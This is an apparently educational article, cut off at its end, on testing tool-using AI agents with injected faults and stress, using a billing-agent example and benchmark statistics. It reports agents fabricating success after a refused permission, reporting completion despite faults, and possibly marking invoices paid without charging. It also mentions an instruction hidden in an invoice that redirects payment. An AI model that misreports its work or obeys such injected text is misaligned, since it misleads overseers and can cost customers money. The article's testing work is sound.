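# Testing the reliability of AI tool use with injected faults and stress

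## What a fault suite for tool-using agents tests

Fault injection is a testing method in which engineers deliberately break part of a system, in a controlled way, to see how the rest behaves. Here, the system is an AI agent, a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as databases, payment services and file systems. Those tools can time out, return wrong data, refuse requests or restart at bad moments. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) note in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* that current tests assume tools respond correctly and on time. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent copes with faults. A fault suite is a set of tasks in which testers deliberately make the tools fail.

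A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action by sending the model's tool calls. It also returns the results, handles retries and keeps the history of the run. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes a loop in which the model decides which tool to call and with what inputs, the harness runs the tool, and the output goes back to the model as a new observation. The loop ends when the model decides that it needs no further calls.

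Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that means developers don't have to write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and tool. A client inside the harness sends requests to servers, which provide the tools and respond. When the current version came out in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. In that version, no session links a request to earlier ones. The server can therefore treat a repeated request to charge a customer as a new charge, unless the tool itself can recognise repeats.

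### A billing agent and its clean run

Suppose a company asks an agent to collect the unpaid invoices and email the finance department the total. In a clean run, one with no injected faults, the agent makes seven tool calls.

1. Read the unpaid invoices. Result: Alder owes $120, Birch $80, Cedar $200.
2. Charge Alder $120. Result: charged.
3. Charge Birch $80. Result: charged.
4. Charge Cedar $200. Result: charged.
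5. Mark the three invoices paid, in one batch. Result: three invoices updated.
6. Read the ledger back. Result: three invoices paid, $400 in total.
7. Email finance: "$400 collected from three customers." Result: sent.

Calls 1 and 6 only read data. The other five have side effects, which are changes that a tool call makes in the world. These make a failed run of this task worse than a failed run of a quiz. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that side effects generally can't be rolled back, and that outsiders may see them and react before the agent has finished. A refund returns Birch's $80, but it doesn't unsend the email or undo whatever finance did after reading it.

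### One call from request to result

Call 3, the charge to Birch, passes through seven steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Choice | The model names the charging tool, the customer Birch and the amount $80 | The model picks the wrong customer or amount |
| 2. Request | The MCP client sends a message with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifying number | The network loses the message, or the server rejects it as malformed |
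| 3. Check | The server validates the arguments and contacts the payment service | The service is down, or refuses because too many requests came at once |
| 4. Action | The payment service charges Birch's card | The charge takes minutes, or the service restarts halfway |
| 5. Reply | The server returns a result, with a flag that marks it as an error or not | The reply never arrives, or its contents are wrong |
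| 6. Return | The harness hands the result to the model as text | The harness stops waiting too early, resends the request, or cuts the text short |
| 7. Reading | The model takes in the result and chooses the next call | The model reads an error as a success |

A fault suite disturbs steps 2 to 5 to test how the agent and its harness behave in steps 1, 6 and 7, which belong to them. Keeping the steps apart also helps with diagnosis, because a failed tool call can have several causes, each needing a different repair. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gives three: the agent wrote a wrong argument, an outside service was unavailable, or the agent never checked a malformed reply.

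Two of these breakdowns are easy to confuse. If the network loses the request at step 2, Birch has paid nothing, but if it loses the reply at step 5, Birch has paid $80. In both cases, the harness receives no reply. MCP's rules do not remove the ambiguity. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) advises clients to set a time limit on every request and cancel when it runs out, but it also warns that the cancellation may arrive after the server has finished the work. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the charge either happened or it didn't, and "unknown" describes only the caller's information.

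### Faults, failures and invariants

The vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust. The standard reference is a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure, in their definition, is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. A fault is the cause. Between the two lies an error, a wrong part of the system's internal state, and many errors never lead to a failure. If a false ledger balance enters the billing agent's history, that is an error. If the agent then checks the balance against the three charges and corrects it before emailing finance, no failure follows. (Programmers also use "error" more loosely, for the message a tool returns when something has gone wrong.)

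The same event can be a failure for one system and a fault for another, as when a payment service's outage is an external fault for the agent that calls it. Below, "fault" means the disturbance that the test introduces, such as a lost reply or a wrong value, and the test checks whether it causes the agent's own work to fail.

A loud fault shows the agent an explicit error, while a quiet fault returns a well-formed but wrong or incomplete result without one. A lost reply usually becomes a loud fault because the harness stops waiting and reports a timeout to the model. Even a loud fault can be uninformative, since the message "request timed out" leaves Birch's $80 as uncertain as before.

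Quiet faults get past the usual safeguards. An MCP tool can declare a schema, a formal description of the shape of its output, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients check structured results against it. This check catches a word where a number belongs, but not an invoice of $8 that should have been $80. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools in the ToolUniverse collection, found that many failures arose while the service was up, because it exposed only part of the underlying data, with missing fields, limited filters or incomplete pages of results. If call 1 returns two of the three unpaid invoices, the billing agent can carry out every remaining step correctly and still leave Cedar's $200 uncollected.

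Early measurements suggest that agents handle quiet faults worse than obvious ones. Iannillo gave three OpenAI models (GPT-4, a smaller variant and o3) five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. When the injector scrambled a tool's output beyond recognition, 37 of 45 runs still ended in a correct answer. When it altered the output only slightly, 20 of 45 did, and nearly all the others ended in a wrong answer with no sign of trouble. Those models are old now and the tasks were tiny, but *AgentCheck* (2026), a test bench whose five agent configurations included some on newer models, shows the same split. Averaged over the five configurations, agents passed 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the fault, when a tool failed to execute properly, and 42% to 52% when the tool returned bad data.

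Faults also differ in persistence, which is how long they last. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A transient fault goes away by itself, like a dropped connection.
- An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts, like a ledger that fails whenever its server is busy.
- A permanent fault stays until someone repairs it, like an expired access key.

The sensible response to a fault depends on whether the fault persists. An agent should retry call 6 after a dropped connection, but if its key has expired, it should stop and report the problem, because retrying forty times would waste time and money.

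A fault suite judges the outcome with two kinds of test. A completion check tests whether the agent finished the task, which for the billing agent means three charges, three invoices marked paid, and one correct email. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every run, finished or not. Here, no customer may pay twice, and no invoice may be marked paid unless its charge went through. An agent that stops after call 3 and explains why fails the completion check but breaks neither invariant.

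Invariants need their own tests because a run can break one even when every call succeeds. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a €1,500 trip budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but their total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid for a ticket without getting a trip.

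### Origins in hardware testing and at Netflix

Engineers began injecting faults in the 1970s by shorting connections on circuit boards and observing the effect. Arlat and colleagues set out a general methodology in *Fault Injection for Dependability Validation* (1990). *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under production-like stress, cites that paper.

Netflix carried the idea into large internet services. Its program Chaos Monkey randomly shuts down virtual machines that run the company's live services, but only during working hours, so that engineers can respond if something breaks. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), written by a team at Netflix, generalises the practice into a controlled experiment. Engineers choose a measurable sign that the system is healthy and predict that it will hold steady. Netflix uses the number of video streams that start each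 second. The engineers then introduce a realistic disturbance for one group of users but not for another, and look for a difference. The paper gives the example of the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If that service fails, the player can start the film from the beginning, so the number of streams should barely change.

Basiri and colleagues argue for testing this way because of how software usually fails. Developers test the path on which everything works and give less attention to the code that handles errors. They cite a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. A test of an agent therefore focuses more on how the agent responds to a broken tool than on the breakage.

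The comparison with an undisturbed group applies directly to agent tests, where the clean run serves as the undisturbed group. Another of Netflix's principles, running the experiments on the live system, does not suit a billing agent, because a customer charged twice by the test loses money, while a viewer whose film starts over is only mildly annoyed. The suite therefore needs a simulated payment service.

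### Heavy load and attackers

Fault injection tests what happens when something breaks, while stress testing covers cases where every tool keeps to its specification but too much happens at once. For example, twenty billing agents might work on the same ledger, or one agent might send two hundred charges in a minute. The two overlap in practice because an overloaded service starts to refuse requests, and Basiri and colleagues count a surge in requests among the conditions that a system should withstand. A stress suite may draw on both methods. It is defined by being hard enough that current agents fail some of it, which lets it measure them and expose weaknesses.

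Attacks, such as an instruction hidden in Birch's invoice that directs the agent to pay a different account, are a separate subject. Avižienis and colleagues include malicious faults in their taxonomy, and *AgentCheck* has a family of security faults beside its other two. Iannillo and colleagues leave attackers out and cover only ordinary production trouble such as misconfiguration, brief outages and malformed outputs. Attacks and ordinary faults are worth keeping apart because an attacker, unlike a flaky network, studies the defence and changes tactics, so a failure rate measured against ordinary faults has a more stable meaning.

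### What changes when the caller is a language model

A conventional program handles a tool error with a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, it might wait two seconds after a timeout and try again, then stop and alert someone after three attempts. An agent reads the error as text and works out its response on the spot. *Errors*, a page in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) TypeScript software kit, shows this with a tool that fetches notes. The model requests a note that doesn't exist, the error message lists the notes that do, and the model tries again with one of them. The page advises developers to put the hint in the message because the model has no other information to work from.

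The wording of an error is part of the fault. A model that receives "charge failed" may try the charge again, but it is more likely to check the payment record first if the message is "charge status unknown, check before retrying". Some errors may never reach the model. MCP separates errors in the execution of a tool, which clients should pass on to the model, from protocol errors, which concern the request. The specification lets clients pass on protocol errors or withhold them, but the TypeScript documentation says the model never sees them. Two harnesses can therefore expose the same model to different versions of one fault, so a tester has to record what the model received.

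An agent can also do things that no programmer listed, such as switching to another tool, asking the user, or answering without any tool. In Iannillo's experiment, some runs ended correctly even though the injector had made a tool hang forever. In all of those runs, the agent never called that tool and did the arithmetic itself. A billing agent can't charge a card by reasoning, but it can skip the ledger and still write the email.

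When a program crashes, it stops and somebody notices, but an agent can carry on after a fault and report success. Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three different harnesses. With faults injected, between 88% and 97% of runs ended without a timeout or a crash, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. Yet the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and it fell by 57% even among runs that ended normally under both conditions. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain so large a drop. A billing agent's closing email is therefore poor evidence that it collected $400, and the tester has to check the charges themselves.

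## Choosing how often agents should fail the suite

Testers can make a fault suite almost as easy or as hard as they like. If they drop the connection on one call in a thousand, nearly every agent will finish a billing task, and if they permanently break the payment service, none will. Neither suite would help a company choose between two agents. To measure agents and find their weaknesses, testers should aim for completion rates nearer to 50% than to 100%. This target doesn't apply to double charges, which are unacceptable at any difficulty.

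### How much one task reveals

School examiners met this problem long before anyone built an agent: a question that every pupil answers correctly doesn't help to rank them. The Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, puts this into numbers. It gives each test-taker an ability a and each task a difficulty b, and the probability of a pass depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

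An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) fitted this model to the test records of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users.

Fisher information measures how precisely a result can estimate an unknown quantity, here the agent's ability. For one pass-or-fail task with pass probability p, it is the squared rate at which p changes with ability, divided by the variance of the result. In the Rasch model, that rate and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so the information does too.

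| Pass rate on the task | Information, p(1 − p) | Tasks needed to match one 50% task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 85% | 0.13 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

Suppose a new version of the billing agent gains one unit of ability. Its pass rate would rise from 50% to 73% on a task the old version passed half the time, but only from 99% to 99.6% on an easier task, and confirming the smaller gain would take thousands of runs.

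The curve is flat near its peak, so testers don't need to hit 50% exactly. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30% to 70% of the time. On seven benchmarks, this cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The remaining tasks ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean an identical order). The same number of tasks picked at random averaged 0.82. None of those benchmarks injected faults, so the result applies to fault suites only by analogy. Other researchers use the rule as a baseline for newer ways of choosing tasks in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026).

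*AgentCheck* shows the same effect with faults. Its best agent configuration passed 105 of 120 cases and its weakest 77, a gap of 23 percentage points. On the 40 cases with quiet data faults, the same two agents passed 29 and 13, a gap of 40 points.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose the billing agent never charges anyone twice in 20 runs where the reply to a charge is lost. If its true rate of double charging were f, the chance of 20 clean runs would be (1 − f)^20, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 14%. So, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the result is compatible with an agent that double-charges in about one run out of seven.

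For larger numbers of runs, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 runs without a failure, and 0.1% after 3,000. These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task resemble each other, so the real bound is higher. Safety engineers work with far stricter targets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

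Injected faults make rare failures show up sooner. Suppose one charge in 200 normally loses its reply, and the agent double-charges in a tenth of the runs where this happens. With three charges per run, about 1.5% of runs lose a reply and 0.15% end in a double charge, so a tester would expect to see one double charge in about 670 ordinary runs. If the injector drops a reply in every run, the tester should see one in about ten runs.

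### Faults that an agent should not get past

Some faults leave no legitimate way to finish the task. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses nine types of fault. Three are transient and go away on a retry half the time. The other six, such as a refused permission, persist through every retry, so the agent has to find another tool or other data, or report that it can't do the job. A billing agent with an expired payment key has no other way to charge a card, so it can only "complete" the task by marking invoices paid without collecting the money.

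On such a task, a completion rate of 100% would be a warning. The right result is an honest failure, where the agent doesn't finish and says so. In one *AgentCheck* case, a tool refuses a request for lack of permission. One agent investigated for several steps and then reported the refusal, while a weaker one made up a success. If a fifth of a suite's tasks contain a fault like this, no honest agent can complete more than 80% of the tasks, and testers should work out that ceiling before they read any scores.

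Testers also have to push an agent past its breaking point to find it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in the company's 2016 book on running large services, advises engineers to load each component until it breaks. Well-built and fragile components look the same below their limits. Past the limit, a well-built component rejects some requests and keeps serving the rest, while a fragile one crashes or fails most of them. The chapter also recommends watching how the component recovers when the load drops, and applying load both gradually and all at once, since the results can differ.

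For the billing agent, the load might be charges per minute. Suppose the payment service starts refusing requests at 100. One agent might slow down and finish late, while another marks the refused invoices as paid. Both agents would get a perfect score on a test that stops at 60.

### Failures to expect and failures to forbid

All of this applies to completion checks, some of which should fail in a stress suite. Invariants need a stricter rule, under which any violation calls for an investigation, however well the agent did otherwise, because a single double charge proves that the agent can double-charge. Even a clean record doesn't prove that it never will, as the 3/n bound shows.

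Rabanser and colleagues make the same separation by leaving safety violations out of their overall reliability score and treating them as hard constraints. An average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves safely the other 99%. Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the same book, gives an example from ordinary software. If a contacts app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers fix it while the app stays up. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down during the repair.

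The same chapter describes the error budget, which is a way to decide how much ordinary failure to accept. Google doesn't aim for 100% reliability, because each further improvement can cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and users on an unreliable phone network won't notice the difference. Each team sets a target, and its budget is the amount of failure the target allows. If the target is to serve 99.999% of queries in a quarter, the budget is 0.001%, and an incident that fails 0.0002% of queries uses a fifth of it. While some budget remains, the team may release new versions. Once it runs out, many teams stop releasing and work on reliability.

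A company could run the billing agent the same way. If it makes 3,000 runs a quarter and wants 99% of them to finish without human help, its budget is 30 unfinished runs. A ledger outage that stalls 12 runs uses 40% of that budget, even though the agent did nothing wrong, because Google also counts outages from outside causes. A double charge doesn't belong in this budget. Failures in the stress suite don't either, because the testers caused those faults on purpose and no customer was waiting.

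### The case for a mandatory gate

Many engineers would object to a suite that is supposed to fail. AWS's *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, part of Amazon's cloud guidance for agent builders, tells teams to make failure-handling tests a mandatory stage of every release. Under this guidance, each production incident becomes a new test, and every change goes through the same tests, however urgent it is and whoever made it. Engineers may also worry that people will stop looking at a test that fails every week, and that a suite that never blocks a release is easy to skip when a deadline is close.

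However, the gate that AWS describes blocks a release when failure handling gets worse. AWS also wants teams to track pass rates over time as a measure of resilience, which would make little sense if the rate always had to be 100%. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a training page on testing coding agents automatically, similarly requires a review before a change that lowers the pass rate is accepted.

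A gate that required perfect completion would also block releases at random. If an agent passes each of 100 tasks 99% of the time, it passes all of them in only 37% of runs, so the gate would reject 63% of releases in which nothing had changed. The team could avoid this by deleting the hardest tests, but those are the most useful for finding weaknesses.

It is better to keep two suites. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, distinguishes capability tests, which should start at a low pass rate, from regression tests, which agents should pass nearly 100% of the time. Once agents reliably pass a capability test, it can "graduate" into the regression suite. A stress suite is made up of capability tests. The regression suite gates releases, and the invariants apply in both suites.

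The objectors are right, though, that a company about to let an agent charge real cards needs an absolute standard, and "no worse than last week" isn't one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into production. For the billing agent, a threshold might be 300 runs with a lost reply and no double charge, which would put the double-charge rate in that situation below about 1%.

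### Setting the difficulty

The simplest control is the fault rate, the probability that any one tool call is disturbed. At a fault rate of q, a run with m calls meets at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. At 17.5% per call, 74% of the billing agent's seven-call runs meet a fault. Longer tasks are therefore harder at the same rate, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out. That study raised the rate from 0 to 50% in steps of ten percentage points and gave every system the same random seeds, the starting numbers that determine where faults fall.

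How much injected faults lower the pass rate depends on how often the agent recovers from them. If each call has a fault with probability q, the agent recovers from each fault with probability s, and nothing else makes it fail, it completes a seven-call run with probability (1 − q(1 − s))^7. This formula assumes that faults are independent and ignores the extra calls that retries add.

| Fault rate per call | Seven-call runs that meet a fault | Runs completed if the agent gets past half its faults | Runs completed if it gets past 90% |
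| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5% | 42% | 77% | 95% |
| 17.5% | 74% | 53% | 88% |
| 27.5% | 89% | 36% | 82% |

For the weaker agent, a fault rate of 17.5% is about right. Bringing the stronger agent's pass rate down to 50% would take faults on 94% of its calls, and no real service fails that often. Testers should give a strong agent more severe faults instead of more frequent ones.

Rabanser and colleagues ran into this limit. They disturbed tool calls with a probability of 20% for 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and compared each model's success with and without faults. Most models scored at or near the ceiling, so the test barely separated them. The test bench of Iannillo and colleagues produced the 60% drop in task scores described earlier, and 91% of the faults in its mix were permanent. Its models were also smaller, so the larger drop can't be attributed to persistence alone,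 but making faults more persistent is an obvious first change.

The failure rate also depends on how easy the faults are to notice. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks with one fault per run. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs, compared with 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of the runs where nothing was wrong, so the real rate of noticing wrong values is probably lower than 59%.

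Testers can choose tasks with a pilot, running each task about 20 times without faults and 20 times with them, using an agent of the kind they want to measure. They keep the tasks that the agent nearly always finishes without faults and finishes 30% to 70% of the time with them. Twenty runs are enough for a rough sort, since a task with a true pass rate of 50% will score within that range 96% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% will do so about 1% of the time. It also makes sense to keep some easier and harder tasks, because another agent will pass half the time at a different level of difficulty.

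The clean runs matter because agents' results vary even without injected faults. In Kraishan's experiment, two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Against that baseline, only one of the four faults, a missing tool, clearly lowered recovery.

Testers should also check which runs had a fault. If each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, about a quarter of seven-call runs will have none, which makes them no different from clean runs. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 12% of the runs in the fault condition had no fault, and excluding them increased the measured drop in task scores from 60% to 67%.

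### ReliabilityBench, a suite that was too easy

The agents tested in *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) passed nearly everything. The paper used two models that were already old when it came out, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran both as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and as a Reflexion agent, which adds self-criticism after a failure.

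The benchmark varies how instructions are worded and how often faults disturb tool calls. The first wording level uses synonyms, other date formats and a different order. The second adds irrelevant details, mid-task corrections and paraphrases. The fault levels disturb 7.5%, 17.5% or 27.5% of calls, but the experiments used only the 17.5% level and a condition without faults. Each combination was run twice, for a total of 480 runs per model, plus 320 that tested types of fault separately.

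For Gemini, the paper reports that the pass rate fell from 96.9% with neither stress to 84.0% with both. Each combination of wording and fault level has 80 runs, but 96.9% is 155 passes in 160 runs. The design yields 160 runs with the original wording only if runs with faults are included, so the first figure isn't the pass rate with neither stress. The second figure doesn't match any whole number of passes out of 80; the closest is 67, or 83.75%. The pass rate probably did decline, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

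The separate tests of fault types gave these results, with 80 runs for each:

| Faults injected | Runs passed | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 78 | 97.5% |
| A mixture | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

The paper concludes that rate limits, where a service refuses requests because too many came at once, do the most damage. That may well be true, but this experiment can't show it. The best and worst rows differ by four runs. If timeouts and rate limits were equally hard for agents, a split at least this uneven would still turn up about one time in five, and more often after accounting for the 80 runs being repeats of the same 20 tasks.

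Its broader claims have similar trouble.

| Claim in the paper | What its data show |
| --- | --- |
| Single-run scores overstate reliability by 20–40% | The largest drop reported is 13 points |
| A 90% benchmark score means 70–80% in production | No production runs. Applying the worst reported drop to 90% gives 78% |
| Faults hurt more than rewording | Both cost ReAct 7.5 points and Reflexion 10 |
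| The simpler ReAct design is sturdier | 72 passes against 69, out of 80, at the hardest wording level |
| A variety of faults may help agents adapt | 77 passes with a mixture, 75 with rate limits alone |

The design explains much of this. Tasks averaged between 2.1 and 5.4 calls, depending on the domain. With a 17.5% chance of a fault per call, a two-call task meets a fault in only 32% of runs and a five-call task in 62%, so many of the stress runs contained no faults. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) likewise criticises the benchmark for using short tasks and only two models. By the Rasch formula, a run that agents pass 97% of the time gives about an eighth as much information as one they pass half the time. Varying wording and faults together is still a good idea, and the benchmark's combined condition, which agents pass about 84% of the time, gives more than four times as much information per run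 as the easy one.

### How a hard suite can mislead

Some tasks are hard only because they are broken. Anthropic warns that a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it required 96.124991. With those problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

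An injected fault can break a task by removing information that the agent needs. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end in the same wrong result, although the agent could have found the truth in only one of them. If the injector changes Birch's invoice from $80 to $8 and no other tool shows the real amount, charging $8 is reasonable. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every check. In a fault suite, the tester should produce it with the fault switched on, using the same tools as the agent. If the task can't be finished, the reference solution is a report that says so.

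A low pass rate doesn't show that a suite is rigorous either. When Ndzomga kept only the hardest tasks in each benchmark, the rank correlation fell to 0.64, well below that of a random selection, because tasks that every agent fails can't distinguish between agents. The formula p(1 − p) is symmetrical, so a task agents pass 1% of the time is as uninformative as one they pass 99% of the time.

The pass rate also doesn't predict how reliable an agent will be in production. An agent that completes half the runs in a stress suite may complete nearly all of its real tasks, because the testers chose the suite's tasks and faults for their difficulty. A prediction would also require knowing how often each fault occurs in service. Iannillo and colleagues took their mix of faults from public incident reports, but they caution that it reflects how often people report each kind of failure, so they treat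 it as a stress profile. In a related result without injected faults, She and Lin found that picking the 100 most informative of 519 questions under the Rasch model estimated the agent's full score no better than picking 100 at random, with average errors of 2.92 and 2.94 points. Spreading the selection evenly over the range of difficulty did slightly better, with an average error of 2.65 points, and they adopted that method.

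Even a well-tuned suite goes out of date. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 30–40% to above 80% in about a year. Anthropic notes that large improvements look small near the top of the scale, where only the hardest tasks remain. Ndzomga found that a sudden jump in ability can invalidate a selection of tasks faster than gradual progress does, and recommends occasionally running the full benchmark to check. For a fault suite, the usual remedy is to move the tasks that agents now pass into the regression gate and replace them with longer tasks or with quieter and more persistent faults. Because this makes the old and new pass rates incomparable, testers should run at least one agent on both versions before retiring the old one.

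## Choosing the faults and building the injector

Besides setting a fault rate, which controls how often faults occur, testers have to decide what goes wrong, how long it lasts, which call it affects, what the agent reads about it, and whether the agent has another way to reach its goal. Some of these choices seem minor but change the results by tens of percentage points.

### What goes wrong

Bug reports are one source of realistic faults. Iannillo and colleagues took discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers and had GPT-4o sort 57,240 of them by what had failed and for how long. About three quarters described no failure. In 13,824 of the rest, both the type of failure and its persistence were clear, and the team used these threads to set the mix of faults in its injector, MCP-Injector. The injector has six operators, small routines that each imitate one type of failure.

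| What goes wrong | Share of reports | What MCP-Injector does | Example in the billing task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit error | 71.2% | Returns an error message | The payment service denies access |
| Wrong output | 13.7% | Replaces about a third of the words | The ledger lists other customers and amounts |
| Silence | 8.2% | Lets the call hang forever | The charge to Birch never returns |
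| Malformed result | 4.0% | Returns the wrong type of data | An amount arrives as text instead of a number |
| Delay | 1.5% | Waits 30 seconds | The ledger answers half a minute late |
| Small mistake | 1.4% | Changes one character in about 8% of the words | Birch's invoice shows $90 instead of $80 |

Developers are more likely to report permanent faults than brief ones. A developer whose access key has expired finds the tool broken every time and files a report, but hardly anyone reports a connection that drops once and works on the next try. Of the failures in the mix, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and only 0.75% transient. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias but cite a study of 520 software faults from NASA missions, 61.4% of which were reproducible. That study supports their finding that most failures are permanent, but not a share as high as 91%. A company with logs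 of its own tool calls should count the failures in them and use the public mix for types of failure it hasn't seen yet.

None of the six operators drops part of a result, so testers would have to add the case where call 1 returns only two of the three unpaid invoices. MCP-Injector makes a call hang before the request reaches the tool, so it also doesn't cover a charge that goes through but whose reply is lost.

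Anyone who injects a wrong value also decides how noticeable it is. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Its quiet faults include results that contradict themselves, lack required fields or break the laws of physics, so a careful agent can notice them. Kraishan instead shifted numbers by 20% to 60% or removed an item from a list. An agent can spot an invoice for −$80 from the invoice alone, but to catch $110 in place of $80, it has to look up the amount somewhere else. A test suite needs both kinds of fault and should score them separately.

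### How long it lasts

ToolMaze varies whether the agent sees an explicit error and whether the fault disappears after one call or lasts for the rest of the run, and it tests all four combinations. The table gives the share of runs in which agents recovered after encountering the fault, averaged over nine models. Giving up sensibly counts as recovery when no way forward remains.

| | Gone after one call | Stays |
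| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Quiet fault | 28% | 18% |

An agent can get past a transient error by retrying, without working out what went wrong. A permanent error requires a diagnosis, which may be why recovery falls by more than half. The wording of the errors could also affect recovery, because transient errors in ToolMaze have messages such as "Gateway Timeout", while permanent ones have messages such as "Access Forbidden". This difference is realistic, but a tester would have to use the same message for both kinds to isolate the effect of persistence.

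*Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the project page of the open-source fault injector AgentChaos, lists four schedules. A fault can fire once, on the first three calls, on 30% of calls at random, or on every call. AgentChaos injects faults into the language model's replies rather than the tools' replies, so in the billing task the model's instruction to charge Birch might arrive cut off. In the developers' tests, faults on every call did the most damage. The largest drop under that schedule was 62%, in MapCoder, a programming system that passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger. These results fit ToolMaze's result on persistence, but they are only indirect evidence about tool faults.

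Intermittent faults are the hardest to schedule. A simple method switches the tool between a healthy and a faulty state. Before each call, a healthy tool turns faulty with probability a, and a faulty one recovers with probability d. In the long run, the tool is faulty on a/(a + d) of calls, in bursts that last 1/d calls on average. With a = 0.1 and d = 0.3, a quarter of calls are faulty, in bursts of about three. But a seven-call run that starts healthy has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of containing no faults, so starting the burst at a chosen call is better for short tasks.

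MCP-Injector is an example of such a schedule going wrong. Iannillo and colleagues calculated *a* for the two-state method, but the released software uses it as the chance that an active fault fires on any one call. That chance is below 10% for every type of fault, and the median run in the experiment made only two tool calls. As a result, only 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired were intermittent, although intermittent faults made up 8% of the planned mix. The value of *a* was also doubtful, because it came from the share of reports that describe intermittent failures, which doesn't measure how much of the time an intermittent fault is active.

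### Which call it hits

The same fault does different damage at different points in a task. If the billing agent loses its permissions at call 2, nobody has paid and there is nothing to tidy up. If it loses them at call 5, three customers have paid and the ledger still lists them as owing money. Position mattered for AgentChaos too, where a single early fault cut the pass rate of pipeline systems such as MapCoder by up to 84%. (This is a maximum over a different set of faults from the 62% above, so it doesn't mean that one fault does more harm than many.)

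Fixed placement ties the fault to a particular call. The injector in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* disturbs the first call that matches the task's target, and the fault's persistence determines what happens to later calls. Every agent then faces the same fault at the same point, which makes comparisons fair. Zhu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for placing faults at random, because random placement makes it hard to compare how efficiently agents search for a way around a fault.

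Even a fixed rule can inject faults at unintended points in a task. Kraishan aimed for the middle of each task by waiting until the step number reached half the number of user messages. Tasks had a median of five user messages but seven tool calls, so the median fault fired at step 3, and 42% fired at step 1 or 2.

Random placement takes more runs but covers combinations that no tester thought of. If an injector puts one fault on a random call out of the billing agent's seven, it hits Birch's charge in one run out of seven, so a tester who wants 20 such runs needs about 140. If every call has its own chance of a fault, agents that make more calls also meet more faults, which makes the agents harder to compare.

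Measurement and comparison therefore need fixed placement, while random placement is better for finding new weaknesses. When a random fault exposes a weakness, the tester can look up the fault's position in the log and repeat the fault there in a fixed test.

### What the agent reads

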